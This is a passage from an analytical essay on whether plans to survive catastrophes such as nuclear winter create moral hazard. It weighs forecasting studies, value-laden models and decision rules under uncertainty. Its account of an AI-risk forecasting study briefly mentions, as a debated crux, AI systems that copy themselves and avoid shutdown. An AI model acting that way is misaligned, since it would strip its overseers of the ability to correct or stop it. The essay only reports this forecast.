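The institute also tested whether a longer and more structured debate would narrow disagreement. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people in spring 2023 who disagreed about the danger from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

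| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but the debate may not have caused the drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap between them.

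The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. They point out that a much better crux may not exist, because two people who both expected a single answer to bring their views together would probably disagree less already.

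The groups were much closer on severe harm over the next thousand years, so a good part of their dispute was about timing. The dispute reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These priors would affect the nuclear question too, because Denkenberger's estimate and Weiler's account of how research could weaken the taboo are both arguments of that kind.

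The study cannot show that debate never works. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not know whether AI is a typical subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports somewhat better results among scholars who ran joint studies with an opponent. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. One explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Those scholars could collect new data on the point in dispute, whereas the people debating AI mostly had to wait until 2030 or 2100 for theirs.

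### When values decide the sign

Whether a calculation finds that a food plan does good or harm can depend on value judgments, as Vasco Grilo's estimates show. *Future benefits of mitigating food shocks caused by abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* (Grilo, 2023) models how famine after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption would affect the long-term future. In the model, less food makes a country poorer, and poverty changes how democratic it is. Grilo scores each country by averaging 14 indices of such things as democracy, peace and happiness. He then averages the country scores into a world score, weighting them by the size of each economy because he assumes that rich countries have more influence on the future.

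*Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks* (Grilo, 2023) estimates how much the value of the future would change if food shortages were fully prevented in one country or everywhere.

| Where nobody goes short of food | Average change in the value of the future | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | +0.37 per cent | −0.73 to +1.99 |
| United States | +0.45 per cent | −0.67 to +2.14 |
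| Germany | +0.19 per cent | −0.30 to +1.00 |
| India | −0.02 per cent | −0.09 to +0.03 |
| Russia | −0.05 per cent | −0.23 to +0.09 |
| China | −0.45 per cent | −1.78 to +0.66 |

In the model, preventing famine does harm on average in 59 of the 145 countries. These results come from the way the model combines countries, not from moral hazard, since the model holds the chance of war fixed. In a world of two countries with equal economies, a democracy that scores 0.8 and a dictatorship that scores 0.2, the average score weighted by the size of each economy is 0.5. If famine halves the dictatorship's economy, the democracy counts for more and the average rises to 0.6, so the famine appears to improve the future. If the scores are instead multiplied by the size of each economy and added up, the total falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the famine counts as a loss. Grilo raises this alternative but is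 unsure which method is better, and no data on food, war or democracy could settle the choice.

Another of the model's results largely repeats an assumption. Grilo assumes a 25 per cent chance that a fall in the world's score would make the future better. The model then gives a 26 per cent chance that feeding the whole world in the most severe nuclear winter would do harm.

Grilo acknowledged that the results were strange and was confused by a model in which the future improves if the Chinese and Indian economies disappear. A commenter, Stan Pinsent, observed that people do not usually hesitate to treat tropical diseases in dictatorships. Grilo replied that common practice is not always right, but was not confident that the model's measure was better than counting people.

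Less startling models also depend on choices of this kind. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the most influential approach to existential risk for building in a moral view that few people hold. Under one of its standard definitions, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, as is human extinction in a nuclear war. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction, and to give the public more say in what follows from the results.

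These choices come before any question about moral hazard. If feeding China counts as a harm, the plan fails even if it has no effect on anyone's willingness to go to war. If saving a life counts the same in every country, the plan's benefit is very large, and only a great deal of moral hazard could cancel it.

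## How to decide when the size of the effect is unknown

A government or funder can sometimes choose well without knowing how much moral hazard an intervention creates. For example, a plan might cut the damage from a catastrophe by 30 per cent, but may also raise the catastrophe's probability by anything from 0 to 60 per cent. By the break-even formula, the plan does net harm if the rise is more than about 43 per cent, so on the available evidence it could be good or bad. If it cut the damage by 38 per cent instead, it would do some net good even if the probability rose by the full 60 per cent. Evidence that the rise could not exceed 40 per cent would also be enough to show that the original plan does net good.

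The size of the effect is therefore a separate question from whether the choice depends on it. For this plan the choice does depend on it, and the usual rules for choosing under uncertainty lead to different choices. To compare the rules, suppose expected damage is 100 without the plan. With the plan, expected damage is 70 if the probability of catastrophe does not rise, 91 if it rises by 30 per cent, and 112 if it rises by 60 per cent.

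### Break-even analysis

US agencies often have to decide on regulations whose benefits they cannot measure. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that they ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. Sunstein, a legal scholar, had run the White House office that reviews regulations. In one of his examples, the Justice Department calculated that its new prison standards would justify their costs if they prevented 1,671 of an estimated 260,000 rapes a year. It did not estimate how many the standards would prevent.

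That figure is reassuring only if there is a reason to think the standards would prevent at least that many, and Sunstein thought the department should have given one. He thinks break-even analysis works best when an agency can put an upper or lower limit on the unknown quantity. Without such a limit, the agency can justify its plan only conditionally. In the running example, it could say that the plan is worthwhile if the rise is below 43 per cent. This is still useful because it shows critics which assumption to attack and researchers what to look for. But Sunstein admits that an agency that goes ahead on this basis is choosing precaution, following a hunch or merely stating its conclusion.

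How an analyst expresses the break-even point can also influence the choice. In Sunstein's example, spending $2 per visit to make toilets accessible to wheelchair users sounds cheap but comes to $1,200 a year for an employee who makes 600 visits. Similarly, a 43 per cent rise in the probability of nuclear war sounds enormous, but if the yearly probability is 1 per cent, the rise is 0.43 percentage points, which sounds like something a food plan might cause.

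Limits can be wrong too. In a draft of his article, Sunstein discusses a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars, whose costs exceeded its measured benefits by about $200 million. He values easier driving at no less than $30 a car and multiplies this by 60,000 cars to get $180 million, which would nearly close the gap, but the correct product is $1.8 million.

In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk reliably will be much better at putting bounds on it. He points out that agencies failed to foresee that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. He also warns against asking only whether a harm will probably stay below the break-even point. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan makes catastrophe 10 per cent more likely, and a 10 per cent chance that it makes catastrophe five times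 as likely. The plan will probably do good, but on average it makes catastrophe 49 per cent more likely, which increases expected damage.

### A single best guess

Someone who wants the lowest expected damage needs to know only the average rise. If every figure from 0 to 60 per cent is equally likely, the average is 30 per cent and expected damage falls from 100 to 91, so the plan should go ahead. It would still have a 29 per cent chance of doing net harm.

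Treating every figure as equally likely is a prior like any other, even if it looks neutral. Someone could instead give a 50 per cent chance to no effect and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over the range. The average rise would then be 15 per cent and expected damage about 80. Someone who thinks the nuclear taboo is fragile might expect a rise of 50 per cent, and so expected damage of 105. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that ignorance is not a probability distribution and that people need not turn all uncertainty into precise probabilities.

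The rule also contains a value judgement, because it gives deaths the plan causes the same weight as deaths it prevents. Someone who thinks causing a war is worse than leaving people unprepared for one could accept the 30 per cent average and still reject the plan.

### Discounting rough estimates

A best guess of 30 per cent leads to the same choice whether it comes from good data or is made up. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected to this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that people should move a rough estimate towards what they expected before they saw it, and further the rougher it is.

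If the prior and the estimate's errors both follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the adjusted figure is

(prior ÷ *s*² + estimate ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* that of the error in the estimate. Suppose a sceptic expects the plan to raise the probability of catastrophe by 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An advocate then produces a calculation that puts the rise at 5 per cent. The table shows how far it should move the sceptic, ignoring the ends of the range for simplicity.

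| Standard deviation of the calculation's error | Weight on the calculation | Adjusted rise | Expected damage with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 per cent | 27.5 per cent | 89 |
| 20 points | 20 per cent | 41 per cent | 99 |
| 30 points | 10 per cent | 45.5 per cent | 102 |

The sceptic should accept the plan if the error is 20 points and reject it if the error is 30, but nobody can measure the error in a calculation about a war that has not happened.

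Karnofsky was mainly concerned with exaggerated benefits, and GiveWell had usually found more unwarranted optimism as it looked further into a cost-effectiveness estimate. The plan's estimated benefit may be exaggerated too. If a funder had expected such plans to cut the damage by 10 per cent, and gave equal weight to that prior and the estimate of 30 per cent, it would now expect a cut of 20 per cent. The break-even point would fall from 43 to 25 per cent, so an average rise of 30 per cent would make the plan harmful.

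Advocates can thus cite Karnofsky to discount the moral hazard, and critics can cite him to discount the benefit. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar complaint in *On Fudge Factors*, published on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that noisy estimates need discounting, but suspected that people adjust the discount until the calculation matches their intuition. Karnofsky conceded that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He still preferred stating an intuition openly to using a formula that leaves out most of what a person knows. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him, said it was meant to show that rough estimates mislead, and that it was much harder to use for precise calculations.

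The philosopher Toby Ord accepted the need to adjust but objected to the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior, an extreme claim backed by little evidence counts for almost nothing. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size *X* has an error just as large, the adjusted figure is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 2 shrinks to 0.4, and a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. An unsupported warning that a food plan would hugely increase the danger of war would therefore worry us less than a warning of a moderate increase. Ord thought normal priors were wrong for some cases with extreme outcomes. If he is right and the prior should have a longer tail, the more alarming warning should be discounted less.

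A Coverage Critic post objects that a proper adjustment requires records of how past estimates compared with results, which charities mostly lack. It also describes the optimizer's curse, in which people who choose the best-looking option from a list tend to be disappointed because it probably looks best partly through error. A funder comparing many plans for surviving catastrophes should therefore expect its favourite to have more moral hazard, or less benefit, than estimated.

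### Ranges of probabilities and precaution

Someone who does not trust any single guess can keep the whole range and choose a rule for deciding with it. Farber discusses one rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results, and another that keeps the odds of a specified bad outcome below a set limit. The table applies both to the plan, along with a third rule that minimises the largest possible regret, which is the gap between a choice's result and the best result available. For the limit rule, the table assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance of war without the plan.

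| Rule | With the plan | Without the plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on best and worst cases | Damage of 91 | Damage of 100 | Go ahead |
| Worst case only | Damage of 112 | Damage of 100 | Reject |
| Smallest possible regret | Regret of up to 12 | Regret of up to 30 | Go ahead |
| Yearly chance of war must stay below 1.2 per cent | Up to 1.6 per cent | 1 per cent | Reject |

These rules don't need a prior over the range, but they still require judgement. Somebody has to decide that the range ends at 60 per cent and, for the weighted average, how much weight to give the worst case. The plan goes ahead unless that weight is more than 71 per cent, so a weight of 50 per cent would approve it and 75 per cent would reject it. No fact about nuclear war makes 50 per cent the better choice. Farber mentions a more elaborate method, by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, that also takes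 account of how likely each theory is and how much the chooser dislikes not knowing which is right. He notes that it is hard to apply under deep uncertainty, because people may be unable to estimate those likelihoods.

Whether to set a limit on the chance of war also depends on which outcome people most want to avoid. Someone who instead set a limit on the chance of a famine that killed a billion people might accept the same plan, since food could prevent that famine even if war became more likely.

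Precaution can also support either choice. Sunstein writes that an agency without good estimates may be opting for precaution, meaning that it regulates in case the danger is real. A government that was cautious in this sense would store food and test greenhouses. A person who shares Weiler's worries would think it more cautious not to risk weakening the nuclear taboo. Both are guarding against a catastrophe, and an appeal to caution cannot settle which catastrophe matters more.

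It may help to ask which mistake would be easier to undo. Sunstein notes that an agency can act or hold back while it gathers more information, and that its choice should depend partly on whether that choice can be reversed. A government can cancel a research programme on resilient foods, but it may not be able to restore a taboo that the programme has weakened. Waiting is not fully reversible either, because if war comes first, it will be too late to develop the foods.

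### Dividing money among worldviews

A large funder can fund causes that depend on different answers. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, supported causes that rank highly under only some of the worldviews it favoured. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. For example, helping farmed chickens is an outstanding use of money if chickens matter even a tenth as much as people, but a poor one if they hardly matter.

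Karnofsky's case for dividing a budget among worldviews requires strong uncertainty and sharply diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and spending ten times as much on a cause does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, putting the whole budget into the best one achieves 10 units, while dividing it equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky also imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. He does not recommend dividing a budget this way to someone giving $100,000 a year or less, or to anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

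Dividing the money works less well when people with one worldview think another group's project is dangerous. People who give chickens no moral weight think helping them wastes money but endangers no one. Weiler fears that preparing for nuclear war could help cause one, and people who share her worldview would have little reason to agree in advance to fund such preparations.

Funding half of a plan may also be worse than funding all of it. Suppose spending half the money cuts damage by 20 per cent instead of 30, while the announcement alone could still raise the probability of war by up to 60 per cent. The break-even point falls to a 25 per cent increase in that probability, and expected damage in the worst case rises from 112 to 128. Dividing the money makes more sense if moral hazard grows with the amount of preparation than if it comes from announcing the plan.

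Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to fixed yearly budgets even when no project does harm. Suppose that an extra million dollars would do 6 units of good in prevention or 2 in preparation this year, and that the figures are reversed next year. Moving a million from preparation to prevention this year, and back next year, would gain 4 units for each cause, but fixed budgets prevent this. Sempere suggests letting the worldviews trade, though the result might depend on who bargains best. He would prefer that funders estimate how much they value each cause relative to the others, but admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. A funder that could make good estimates would have less reason to divide its money.

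### Changing the plan

Farber thinks break-even analysis can encourage officials to consider only whether to accept or reject a proposal as it stands. The Justice Department's prison standards passed the test so easily that some commentators asked for stronger ones, but the department refused for reasons Farber found dubious. A funder worried about moral hazard can also look for a better plan. In the running example, a change that removed three-tenths of any adverse effect would lower the top of the range from 60 to 42 per cent, just below the break-even point.

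Governments could try to achieve this by describing the plan as protection against any global crop failure, an approach that worries Weiler less. Some of the geoengineering experiments suggest that very optimistic descriptions do the most harm, but that is a better reason to make modest claims than to avoid the word "nuclear". A defence minister will also know that the greenhouses could be used after a nuclear war, even if the public description doesn't mention it.

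Making the plan useful in other disasters would help more reliably than renaming it. If the plan also prevented damage from volcanic eruptions and crop diseases equal to 12 per cent of the expected damage from war, it would break even at the top of the range. This benefit does not depend on what people believe about the plan, though engineers would have to show that it was real.

Less publicity should reduce risk compensation, as road safety research on unnoticed safety measures suggests. But the leaders who decide on war would know about a national food plan even if the public did not. A rival that discovered a secret plan might also find it more alarming than an open one. Secrecy could also make the plan less effective, since farmers and factories have to practise. If a secret plan cut damage by 25 per cent instead of 30, the break-even point would fall to 33 per cent, and secrecy would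 have to remove 44 per cent of the adverse effect to bring the whole range below that point.

Pairing the food plan with prevention reduces the plan's danger only if it makes prevention more likely or changes how leaders respond to the food. If a government adopted the plan along with measures that cut the probability of war by 11 per cent, the combination would do no net harm compared with doing neither, even if the food plan raised that probability by 60 per cent. But if the government would have adopted the prevention measures anyway, adding the food plan could still increase expected damage by 12 per cent.

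A little evidence from other fields suggests that accompanying policies can change behaviour. For example, planning rules may help explain why the levee effect can reverse. The geoengineering experiments provide little evidence on whether pairing geoengineering with other policies helps, because most found no fall in support for emission cuts even when people read about geoengineering alone.

A plan to feed people after a nuclear war would need to be paired with a measure that reliably makes war less likely, and experts disagree about which measures do. Founders Pledge gives the example of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which some scholars think is desirable and others do not. A government that paired its food plan with such a promise might add a second unknown effect on the probability of war.
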